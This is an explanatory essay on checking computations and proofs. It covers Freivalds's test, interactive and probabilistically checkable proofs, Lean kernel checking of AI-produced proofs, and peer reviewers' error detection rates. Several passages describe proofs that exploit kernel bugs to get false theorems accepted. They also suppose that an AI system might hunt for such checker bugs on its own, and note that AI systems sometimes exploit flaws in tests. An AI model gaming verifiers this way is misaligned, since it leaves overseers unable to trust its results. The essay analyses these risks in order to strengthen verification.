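If the coins give *r* = (1, 0), then *Br* = (5, 7) and *A*(*Br*) = (19, 43). *Cr* is also (19, 43), so the false claim passes. If they give (0, 1), then *Br* = (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) = (22, 50), but *Cr* = (22, 51), so the checker rejects the claim. The checker would also reject it with (1, 1) but not with (0, 0), so it catches the error with two of the four possible columns.

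The check catches an error with probability at least one half, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose *C* has a wrong entry in column *j* of some row, and the checker has flipped every coin except the one for column *j*. That coin decides whether the wrong entry counts towards the row's total, so the discrepancy in the total differs between heads and tails. It can be zero for at most one of them, so at least one of the two outcomes reveals the error. A false product passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

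For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take at most 80 million additions and multiplications, while computing the product in the ordinary way takes about 2 billion. With the same 80 million operations, a checker could instead recompute 40,000 entries of *C* chosen at random. If one of the million entries were wrong, this would find it 4% of the time.

Freivalds's checker uses all three matrices in every round, so it saves calculation rather than reading. The coin flips must stay secret until *C* is fixed, because a producer who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of *C* undetected.

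### A proved gap between producing and checking

Freivalds's test takes about *n*² operations, and a checker who has to read *n*² entries can't do much better. The gap between computing a product and checking it therefore depends on the fastest way to compute the product, which nobody knew until recently. Maier (2026) recounts the history in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81 operations. By 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, which would have made the gap smaller than any positive power of *n*.

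In October 2026 OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable for multiplying matrices of complex numbers. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended this to every field (a number system with the usual arithmetic, including division). They also showed that the ingredients of the proof could not yield a lower exponent. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no other method can give a lower one. The main result comes with a version in Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of that version on 5 December, which passed two separate checking programs.

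For square matrices, producing a result takes about *n*^2.25 operations and checking it takes about *n*². This gap has been proved, whereas P ≠ NP is still a conjecture. The gap is also modest, since the ratio is only the fourth root of *n*, ignoring constant factors. That is 10 for matrices with 10,000 rows and 100 for matrices with 100 million.

OpenAI's manuscript also has a bound for each size, which Maier gives as at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. (The Lean version covers the exponent but not this constant.) The bound can be used to work out the size above which checking a product must take fewer multiplications than computing it. Twenty rounds of coin flips use up to 20*n*² multiplications, which is more than the bound for any matrix with fewer than about 2.6 million rows. But if the checker replaces the coins with random whole numbers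 from a range of about a million, only one value in a million can hide an error, so a single round is as reliable as the 20 were. That round takes 3*n*² multiplications, which is below the bound when *n* is greater than 1,296. In practice, checking takes less work than computing at much smaller sizes, because the methods with the lowest exponents are useless at realistic sizes and computers use slower ones.

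For some rectangular matrices, the gap between the work of multiplying them and the work of checking the product nearly disappears. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying a matrix with *n*² rows and *n* columns by one with *n* rows and *n*² columns takes barely more than *n*⁴ operations. The product has *n*⁴ entries, so a checker who reads all of it does nearly as much work as the producer.

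### Questioning the producer

Nobody knows a test as simple as Freivalds's for most long calculations. But a checker who can question the producer can confirm far more than one who can only read. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, defined *interactive proofs*, in which the checker flips coins and exchanges messages with a producer who may have unlimited computing power. *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, by Arora, Lund and colleagues, traces the work that followed.

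Suppose a producer claims that two networks of 1,000 people are different, meaning that no renaming of the people turns one into the other. Such a renaming would be a short witness that the networks are the same, but nobody knows of a short witness that always works for showing that they differ. With interaction, the checker can secretly choose one of the networks by a coin flip, shuffle its names, and ask the producer which one it was. If the networks really differ, a powerful enough producer can always tell. If they are the same apart from names, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the producer has to guess, and the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is about one in a million.

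The method that made interactive proofs so powerful is a way to check a sum with too many terms to add up. A small example is the sum of *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy* over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, but suppose the producer claims it is 5.

1. The checker asks for a formula in *x* alone that gives the sum over the two values of *y*. The correct formula is 4*x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. To support a total of 5, the producer has to send a wrong one, such as 5*x*.
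2. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 37. The producer's formula gives 185, while the correct value is 148. Because 4*x* and 5*x* are equal only at *x* = 0, 100 of the 101 possible picks leave the producer defending a false number.
3. The checker now asks for a formula in *y*, with *x* fixed at 37. The correct one is 37 + 74*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 148. The producer needs 185, so has to send another wrong one, such as 37 + 111*y*.
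4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 52. The producer's formula gives 5,809. The checker works out *g*(37, 52) directly, gets 3,885, and rejects the claim.

Each false answer commits the producer to another, until the last is about a single value that the checker can compute. The probability that the producer avoids detection here is at most 2 in 101, and the checker can make it as small as they like by drawing the random numbers from a wider range.

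With four terms, this takes more work than adding them up. But the number of groups of 300 mutual friends in a network of 1,000 people is also a sum of this kind, with one variable per person and about 10³⁰¹ terms, and the conversation needs only about 1,000 rounds. The network has no such group exactly when the sum is zero. So the checker can confirm that no such group exists, even though no short witness for this is known, provided a producer can answer.

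In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, followed by Adi Shamir, showed that interactive proofs exist for every question in the class PSPACE. PSPACE consists of the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and co-NP, and most researchers suspect it is much larger than either.

Assuming a producer with unlimited computing power helps in proving theorems about what interaction can achieve, but no real producer has such power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, designed interactive proofs for work that a real computer can do. A server runs a computation for a client and then proves that the result is correct. The server's work stays polynomial, and the client's grows only slightly faster than the length of the input.

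### The PCP theorem

In a conversation, the producer has to be available to answer the checker's questions. A document can replace the producer if it already contains an answer to every question the checker might ask. The checker can then choose a few questions at random and look up the answers. The *PCP theorem* (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proofs") is about how few lookups a checker needs.

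In 1991, Babai and colleagues showed that anyone with a formal proof can turn it into what they called a transparent proof, which a checker can test using random numbers. The time needed for the test depends on a fixed power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Logarithms grow very slowly. Babai and colleagues note that the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300.

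Arora and colleagues then proved that the number of bits the checker reads from the proof need not grow at all. For any formal statement and any limit on the length of its proof, there is a way of writing proofs and a random test with two properties:

- Completeness: if the statement has a proof within the limit, the producer can write a document that always passes.
- Soundness: if it has no such proof, every possible document fails with a probability of at least one half.

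Repeating the test makes a wrong acceptance as unlikely as the checker wants. In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis several thousand pages long. After the author rewrites it, a colleague who reads 300 bits accepts a false claim with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Johan Håstad showed that three bits are enough to catch a false claim about half the time if the colleague tolerates a slight chance of rejecting a correct proof.

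As Arora remarks, this sounds implausible. A single wrong line invalidates a proof, and checking 300 bits from thousands of pages seems likely to miss it. Copying the wrong line throughout the document would make it easy to find, but a dishonest producer would leave out the copies. The format must therefore ensure that no document for a false statement can pass most of the tests. Sudan (2009) likewise explains in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that random consistency checks can reveal errors, provided that proofs have to follow a carefully chosen format.

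### How the rewriting spreads an error

Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* (1998) explains one way to build such a format. The first step is to translate the claim that a statement has a proof of at most a given length into a long list of conditions on a string of zeros and ones, each involving at most three bits. A string that meets all the conditions amounts to a proof. A flawed proof breaks at least one condition, and a checker who read the bits in that condition would see the flaw. But there may be millions of conditions and only one broken, so a spot check would probably miss it.

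The producer therefore encodes the string as a polynomial, an expression built from variables by addition and multiplication. Suppose the string is only four bits long. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 (one with no power of *x* above *x*³) takes those four values at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The producer writes down this polynomial's values at every whole number from 0 to 100 instead of the four bits, keeping only remainders after division by 101 so that the numbers stay small. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 can agree at no more than three of these points, so changing one bit of the string changes at least 98 of the 101 values.

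This spreads out a change in the string, but a proof can be wrong from the beginning, so the encoding also has to include the conditions. The producer combines the polynomial with the list of conditions to get a second polynomial. Each condition has its own point, where the second polynomial is zero exactly when the string meets that condition. The producer then builds further polynomials, each from the one before by a fixed rule. The last one is zero everywhere if the string meets every condition. If even one condition among millions fails, the last polynomial is not zero everywhere, and because its degree is low, it can be zero at only a small fraction of points, so the checker can detect the failure at almost any point.

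A dishonest producer won't follow this recipe, so the checker also has to test whether the document has the right form. The document is a set of tables, one for each polynomial, and the checker makes three kinds of random test:

- Along a random straight line through a table, do the values fit a single polynomial of low degree?
- At a random point, does each table follow from the one before by the fixed rule?
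- At a random point, is the last table zero?

A producer trying to prove a false statement has to fail somewhere. Tables that are far from any low-degree polynomial fail the line test on many lines. Tables that are close to such polynomials but don't follow the rules fail at a majority of points, because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree. If the producer does follow the rules, most entries in the last table are nonzero. A table with only a few wrong entries can pass the line test, so before relying on any entry, the checker picks a random line through it and checks that the entry fits the other values on that line.

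The number of lookups in this version still grows slowly with the length of the proof. To reduce it to a constant, Arora and colleagues used an idea from Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra. After choosing which places to look at, the checker would normally do a small calculation on what it finds there and accept or reject. The claim that this calculation ends in acceptance is short and formal, so the producer can add a probabilistically checkable proof of it for each possible choice of places. The checker then reads a few bits of that short proof instead of everything the calculation would have used. If the outer test looks at *q*₁(*n*) places and the inner one at *q*₂(*n*), the combined test looks at only about *q*₂(*q*₁(*n*)).

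Reading so little requires a longer document. Harsha and Sudan, in *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, describe a test that reads 16 bits, always accepts a correct proof and rejects any proof of a false statement with a probability close to one half. But the length grows slightly faster than the cube of the original, so a proof of a million symbols would grow to more than 10¹⁸. Babai and colleagues kept the growth much smaller, but their checker has to read more. Their rewriting raises the length *N* to the power 1 + *ε*, where *ε* can be as small as the producer likes, though the checker's work increases as *ε* shrinks. With *ε* = 0.1, a billion symbols become about eight billion, apart from constant factors.

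Passing the test is evidence that the statement has a proof, but a document with a few wrong bits will usually pass too. Babai and colleagues give a procedure that repairs each bit separately. A checker who reads 300 bits also doesn't learn why the theorem is true.

### What a partial checker needs to use it

The first condition is that the statement and the proof are both formal, with fixed rules for deciding whether one line follows from the others. Babai and colleagues point out that a fully formal theorem must include its definitions, the axioms it relies on and the rules of logic, which makes it "very large and ugly", though computers can handle it.

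Their checker doesn't even have time to read the whole statement, so the statement has to be in an error-correcting code, which spreads every small change over many places, as the polynomials do for the proof. Otherwise the producer could change one symbol of the statement and supply a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the checker read the full statement and counting only the bits it reads from the proof.

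The partial checker can't do the rewriting, because that would require reading the whole proof. The work is mechanical and takes polynomial time, so it is reasonable to ask a producer who already has a formal proof to do it. Babai and colleagues imagined one small, reliable computer monitoring a "herd of supercomputers" with unreliable hardware and software. The supercomputers would put their results into the special format, and only the small machine would have to be trustworthy.

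The last condition is that the producer can't predict the checker's random choices. A producer who knew which 300 bits the checker would read could make those consistent and fill the rest with anything. The document must also stay fixed while the checker reads it. Babai and colleagues considered letting the producer supply a program that computes any requested bit, which would avoid storing the whole document. But the program's answers could then depend on earlier requests. Their remedy is to run a second copy separately, repeat one of the requests chosen at random, and reject if the answers differ.

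The checker of an ordinary prose argument can easily meet the condition about randomness but cannot meet the other two. Legal opinions and safety cases have no fixed rules for deciding whether a conclusion such as "the risk is therefore acceptable" follows from the paragraph before it. Without such rules, there is no list of small conditions to turn into polynomials, so even a willing producer cannot do the rewriting. The checker is left with the original text, where a single flaw among 1,000 steps stays in one place and 100 random checks have a 10% chance of finding it. That figure assumes that a checker who reads the flawed step will recognise the flaw, but in some long arguments nobody involved can locate it.

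Translating the argument into a formal language would satisfy the first condition, but someone who understands the argument must check that the translation is faithful. Mathematical proofs can often be translated this way. An ordinary computer can then usually check every line, so there is much less need to sample.

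## Can a computer check let someone rely on a proof that nobody has read?

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that a computer usually does it. Computers have been checking formal proofs line by line since the late 1960s. The programs are called *proof assistants* because most of them also help write proofs.

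A reader who relies on a computer check doesn't have to follow the proof, but they still have to know what it proves and trust the program that checked it.

### Inside a proof assistant

Most AI systems that write formal proofs use Lean. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that code was correct, as Computational Complexity (2026) recounts. The multiplication of 83 by 97 takes one line in Lean:

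```
theorem product : 83 * 97 = 8051 := by rfl
```

The word `product` is only a name. The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof follows the `:=`. Here the proof is `by rfl`, an instruction to compute both sides and confirm that they are equal. If someone changes 8051 to 8015, Lean reports an error.

Lean expands the instruction into a complete proof in its underlying logic and passes this to the *kernel*, the small part of the program that does the final checking. In this logic, a statement is a "type", roughly a kind of object, and a proof of it is an object of that kind. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a producer applies this function to an object, the kernel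 checks that the object is a proof of A, not of a similar statement. Checking a long proof mostly means making a huge number of these comparisons.

It doesn't matter how the producer found the proof. It may come from a mathematician, a buggy search program or a language model that guesses, and the worst outcome is that the kernel rejects it. So only the kernel has to be right, and it is short enough for other people to write their own version from scratch and run the same proof through both. Nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, is one such version.

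This is much better than a spot check. A kernel goes through all the steps, and if it has no bugs, its detection probability for a flawed step is 100%. But it tests only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, showed in two lines how little that can mean:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

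Lean's kernel correctly accepts this code. The top line redefines `+` for whole numbers as multiplication, so the theorem below it means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. Rute pointed out that neither Lean's ordinary build nor a separate program for rechecking proofs reports an error, and that the command for displaying a theorem prints `1 + 0 = 0`.

Someone relying on this theorem can ignore the proof, `by rfl`, but has to understand the statement and what each symbol in it refers to, which here means reading one extra line. In a theorem about integrals or prime numbers, each term's definition uses other definitions, many levels deep. Most people build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems, instead of writing their own. Someone would probably discover a mistake in one of its basic definitions when they tried to prove a familiar fact and couldn't.

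### Kepler's oranges and Scholze's doubts

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no packing of equal balls fills more space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of mathematics and long computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof. They had found no serious mistake, but they had run out of energy. The head of the panel reported that they were "99% certain" it was correct. That figure was the referees' estimate of their own reliability, and nobody could test it.

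Hales decided to have a computer check his proof of the Kepler conjecture. The project, Flyspeck, began in 2003 and finished in August 2014, and 22 people signed the resulting paper. They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking the proof's inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Anyone who still doubts the conjecture now has to doubt either the formal statement, which is short, or the programs, which many people have used for other things.

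In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Hales had understood his proof and wanted to convince the world, but Scholze wanted to convince himself, because he still had "some small lingering doubts" about the theorem. Johan Commelin led the project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment. According to Lean's slides from June 2026, the team verified and simplified the proof, with only minor corrections, "without fully understanding" it.

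That is possible because a large formal proof consists of many smaller statements, and each contributor can prove one without knowing what it is for. A kernel also catches flaws in how the parts fit together, which people can miss when they divide up a proof to read. It would reject the false proof that 8,051 is prime, because the formal square-root rule requires dividing by every prime up to the square root, and the division by 83 would be missing.

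The project also showed that the length of a passage is a poor guide to how much reasoning it omits. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that Scholze's paper reduced his theorem, in under ten lines, to a more concrete statement with a proof of about eight pages. The community formalised the eight pages in six months, he said, but needed over a year for the reduction. Someone who spot-checked random lines of that text would rarely have picked one from the reduction.

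### Four questions about 17 million lines

Unlike Scholze, who could explain his proof to anyone who asked, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, could not yet do so when he released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. He published the Lean code with a four-page note and no paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He could therefore only partly check his own proof. Reading the code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days.

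Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published a guide to such claims, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In October, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Some people thought the code made those papers certainly correct. Others thought it meant little, because Lean has had bugs and AI systems sometimes exploit a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Buzzard argued that Lean code is important evidence, but that if an AI system wrote it, someone has to run some tests before relying on it. In many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

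Buzzard's four questions are whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. In a joint statement on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof. Their findings, as TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* lists them, match the four questions.

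**Is the statement right?** In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is one line:

```
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the formal statement is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Mathematicians have always left out the negative even numbers, where the function is zero for simple reasons. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns it one. Excluding 1 keeps this artificial value from affecting the hypothesis.

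A number theorist can check that line in a minute, but it also depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`, which there are good reasons to trust. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before anyone had a proof of it, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make Alpöge's task easier. Loeffler and Stoll also used the same definitions to prove known results, including Dirichlet's theorem that every arithmetic progression contains infinitely many primes unless its terms share a common factor. A badly wrong definition would probably have hindered those proofs. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

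Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. His public record also includes a rebuild on a machine with no network connection. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the rebuild reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly. Dozens of other people built the library and got the same file. The match matters because a report of no errors in one file would be no evidence about a different file.

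Compiling is a weak test by itself. Rute's two lines compile, and so does a file that contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, although Lean prints a warning.

**Does it prove exactly that statement?** Lean's *Comparator* checks this. Somebody other than the producer writes a short file with the statement and a `sorry` where the proof should go. Comparator builds the producer's code in a restricted environment, exports the result, and checks that the exported theorem matches the one in the short file, including every definition it uses. It also checks which axioms the proof relies on and runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks, through nanoda. Comparator rejects Rute's trick because `+` still means addition in the short file.

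The axioms matter because a producer could declare the Riemann hypothesis as a new axiom and then "prove" it in one step. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Alpöge's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independent comparison tools confirmed that he had proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.

The same procedure had already been tried on a large proof. In early September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator matched its statement to the one in Mathlib, and Buzzard looked for cheating, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes. But that proof follows a human exposition from 1995 that specialists have studied for decades, so there would have been excellent reasons to believe the theorem even if the Lean check had been worthless.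 The Riemann hypothesis had no published human proof to provide similar support.

### Does it exploit a bug?

Buzzard's fourth question stopped being hypothetical in July 2026. Lean's source files can contain programs that run while the code compiles, and Patrick Hulin found, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that a malicious program of this kind could make the kernel accept any theorem. According to the Lean release notes of 22 July 2026, there was little cause for alarm, because such programs already had more direct ways to cheat and anyone who used Comparator was safe.

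Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about what happens when one repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. The proof contained no `sorry`, but it was wrong because it relied on a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. According to skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which every statement follows, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported the bug.

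This bug worked even against Comparator. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but according to the Lean release notes of 28 July 2026, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. A false theorem therefore got past two kernels that different people had written in different languages. Lean isn't unusually bad. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

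The Hindustan Times, in its account of the Riemann proof, gives the usual argument for cross-checking, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument about honest mistakes, which are unlikely to hit a separate bug in every kernel. But a producer who is trying to cheat could exploit a different bug in each kernel, if each has one. An AI system that has learned to get its proofs accepted by whatever means work might search for such combinations of bugs without being asked.

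For the Riemann proof, the communities took precautions against both. They checked an inert export, a plain list of definitions and proofs with no runnable programs, using Lean's kernel and several others. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. According to HeadTopics, con-leche took about 3 minutes to check the export and nanoda took about 28. Another checker, lean4lean, at first hit a limit on computation steps in five of the files, but passed them after Sutherland raised the limit.

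A proof that a checker for Lean is sound implies that Lean's logic is free of contradictions. Gödel showed that no consistent logic of this strength can prove that about itself, so the proof has to rest on slightly stronger assumptions than Lean's, though few mathematicians would worry about those. Relying on the proof also means assuming that the hardware works and that the compiler translated the checker correctly.

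Suppose someone gave Alpöge's announcement one chance in a thousand of being right and now puts the odds at a thousand to one in its favour. By Bayes' rule, they must think that only about one false proof in a million would pass all the checks. That is easy to believe for false proofs that nobody designed to fool a kernel. For a proof built to deceive, the estimate would have been wrong about the tools of early July, and the case for it now rests mainly on con-leche and con-ron. Understanding AI concludes that the proof can be wrong only if all the verification programs have unnoticed bugs at once. That seems right, provided the formal statement is the correct one, and this statement is about as safe as a formal statement can be.

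### Correct, and understood by nobody

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a proof that only a computer has checked fully counts as a proof. For practical reasons, mathematicians want to know not only that a proof is correct but also which ideas made it work and where else those ideas apply.

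A shorter version may come fairly soon. In the letter that thezvi quotes, Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument massively, probably at once. This has already happened on a smaller scale with one of OpenAI's October papers, which proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis in 49 pages. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł, at New York University, had condensed that argument to half a page. Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, has already posted a draft explaining the methods in Alpöge's proof, but nobody has yet published a version of the whole proof that people can read.

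The formal proof makes this work safer. Someone who wants to replace 100,000 lines with a two-page argument can formalise the replacement and see whether the rest still compiles. If it does, they know they haven't broken anything, even if they don't understand the other 17 million lines.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years afterwards, and general acceptance among mathematicians. These rules date from a time when acceptance meant that experts had read the proof. A proof can't satisfy them just by passing a kernel's check, however reliable the kernel is.

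### When experts disagree about the statement

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions fit experiments extremely well, but nobody had shown that the equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. Showing this is half of another of the Clay institute's million-dollar problems. The AI-written proof consists of about a million lines of Lean and 1,147 pages of prose.

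OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and relied on the computer to check the logic. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof.

They were partial checkers who spent their effort on the part a kernel can't do, which seems the right way to divide the work. But their job was much harder than checking the Riemann statement. "Every zero of this function lies on this line, with these exceptions" has meant the same thing since 1859, while there is no equally short and settled way to state that "this quantum theory exists". Somebody has to decide what kind of object a theory is, which properties it must have, and in what sense a series of approximations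 has to approach it. Each decision goes into the formal statement, and a slightly weaker choice can turn a very hard theorem into an easier one.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks this is what happened. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem, which excludes "weak existence" (also known as compactness) unless the solver establishes properties of the limit by other means. Woit says that OpenAI proved weak existence and has not separately shown a mass gap (the other half of the prize problem) or anything comparable.

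The numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, … don't approach a limit, but every other number does, since those are all the same. A compactness argument guarantees that any sequence that stays within fixed bounds has a subsequence with a limit. In general, it doesn't identify the limit or show whether another subsequence would have a different one. Physicists who approximate a theory on finer and finer grids can use the same reasoning to get a limiting theory about which they know very little.

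The committee and Woit can agree that every line of the Lean code is correct and still disagree about whether the proof solves the problem. Rerunning it through more kernels wouldn't settle that disagreement. Witten called the result a very important milestone, and his view carries weight because he co-wrote the problem description, but a proof can be a milestone without meeting every condition in the description. To settle the question, someone has to compare the definitions in the Lean statement with the exclusion clause, and few people can do that well.

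In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit complained that the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in prose. But if the kernel has checked the proof, that comparison is what remains to be done. His stronger complaint was about secrecy. The committee withheld the 1,147 pages for a month, which left outsiders who doubted the claim with less to examine in the meantime.

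### Proofs that did not match the label

Even when the formal theorem is right, the computer may have checked a different proof from the one the reader has. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, and published a paper and a Lean proof together. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

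This is probably harmless for the result, but not for someone who reads the paper. They might skim a difficult passage, assuming that a computer had checked it, when the computer had checked a different argument. The Lean proof does not protect them from a flawed step in the paper. There is also a dispute about the theorem itself. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* notes, in its introduction to an interview with de Moura, that mathematicians are still debating whether the proof answers the original question, although its logic is impeccable.

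A proof checker's display can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny fake proof that Lean displayed with the check marks of a finished one. The fault was in the software around the kernel and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Anyone who relied on the display would have accepted the fake proof even though the kernel had never approved it.

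These problems are worse for software. A theorem about prime numbers has one statement, but a program has to do many things, and somebody has to think of each one and write it in a specification. For some goals, nobody knows how to write a specification. The proofs also assume that the machinery running the program works correctly. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, an encryption library with machine-checked code, gave wrong results on some ARM processors. The error was in a hand-written substitute for a processor instruction, which the proofs assumed was correct.

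A test of lean-zip, a program for compressing files, shows how both kinds of gap arise. Its developers wrote it in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) described an attempt to break it with Claude and AFL, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. The test found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program stop working, and no proof covered it because nobody had specified how that part should behave.

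The other was in the Lean runtime, the code that runs every Lean program. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Before setting memory aside, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. The total is too big for 64 bits, so it wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, which overwrites the memory after them.

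The test's summary, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), describes the code as remarkably robust and says that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover. The proofs therefore worked as intended for the theorem about decompression. But a user who heard only that lean-zip was "verified" could not have known that a 156-byte archive could corrupt the computer's memory, and checking the proofs with more kernels would not have revealed the problem.

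## How often do people and AI models find the errors in arguments they read?

A proof assistant's kernel catches every flawed step in a formal proof, but people or AI models check most arguments instead. How much a reader's approval should raise our confidence in an argument depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the reader notices an error if there is one. Researchers estimate it by giving readers arguments with known errors and counting how many of those errors they report.

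### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the eight. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a review of research on the subject, nobody spotted more than five. Having reviewers sign their reports or hiding who had written the paper made no difference to how well they did.

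Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger version with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%.

These rates might be too low, because a reviewer who has found three fatal errors has little reason to write down a fourth. But this can't be the main reason the rates are low, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had every reason to keep looking, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. Reviewers most often caught a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

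A reviewer who has an independent 29% chance of catching each error will notice at least one of nine errors about 95% of the time. If a paper has only one error, the same reviewer will miss it 71% of the time. If a paper is equally likely to be correct or to contain a single error, a favourable report from a reviewer who never objects to correct papers raises the probability that it is correct from 50% to only about 58%.

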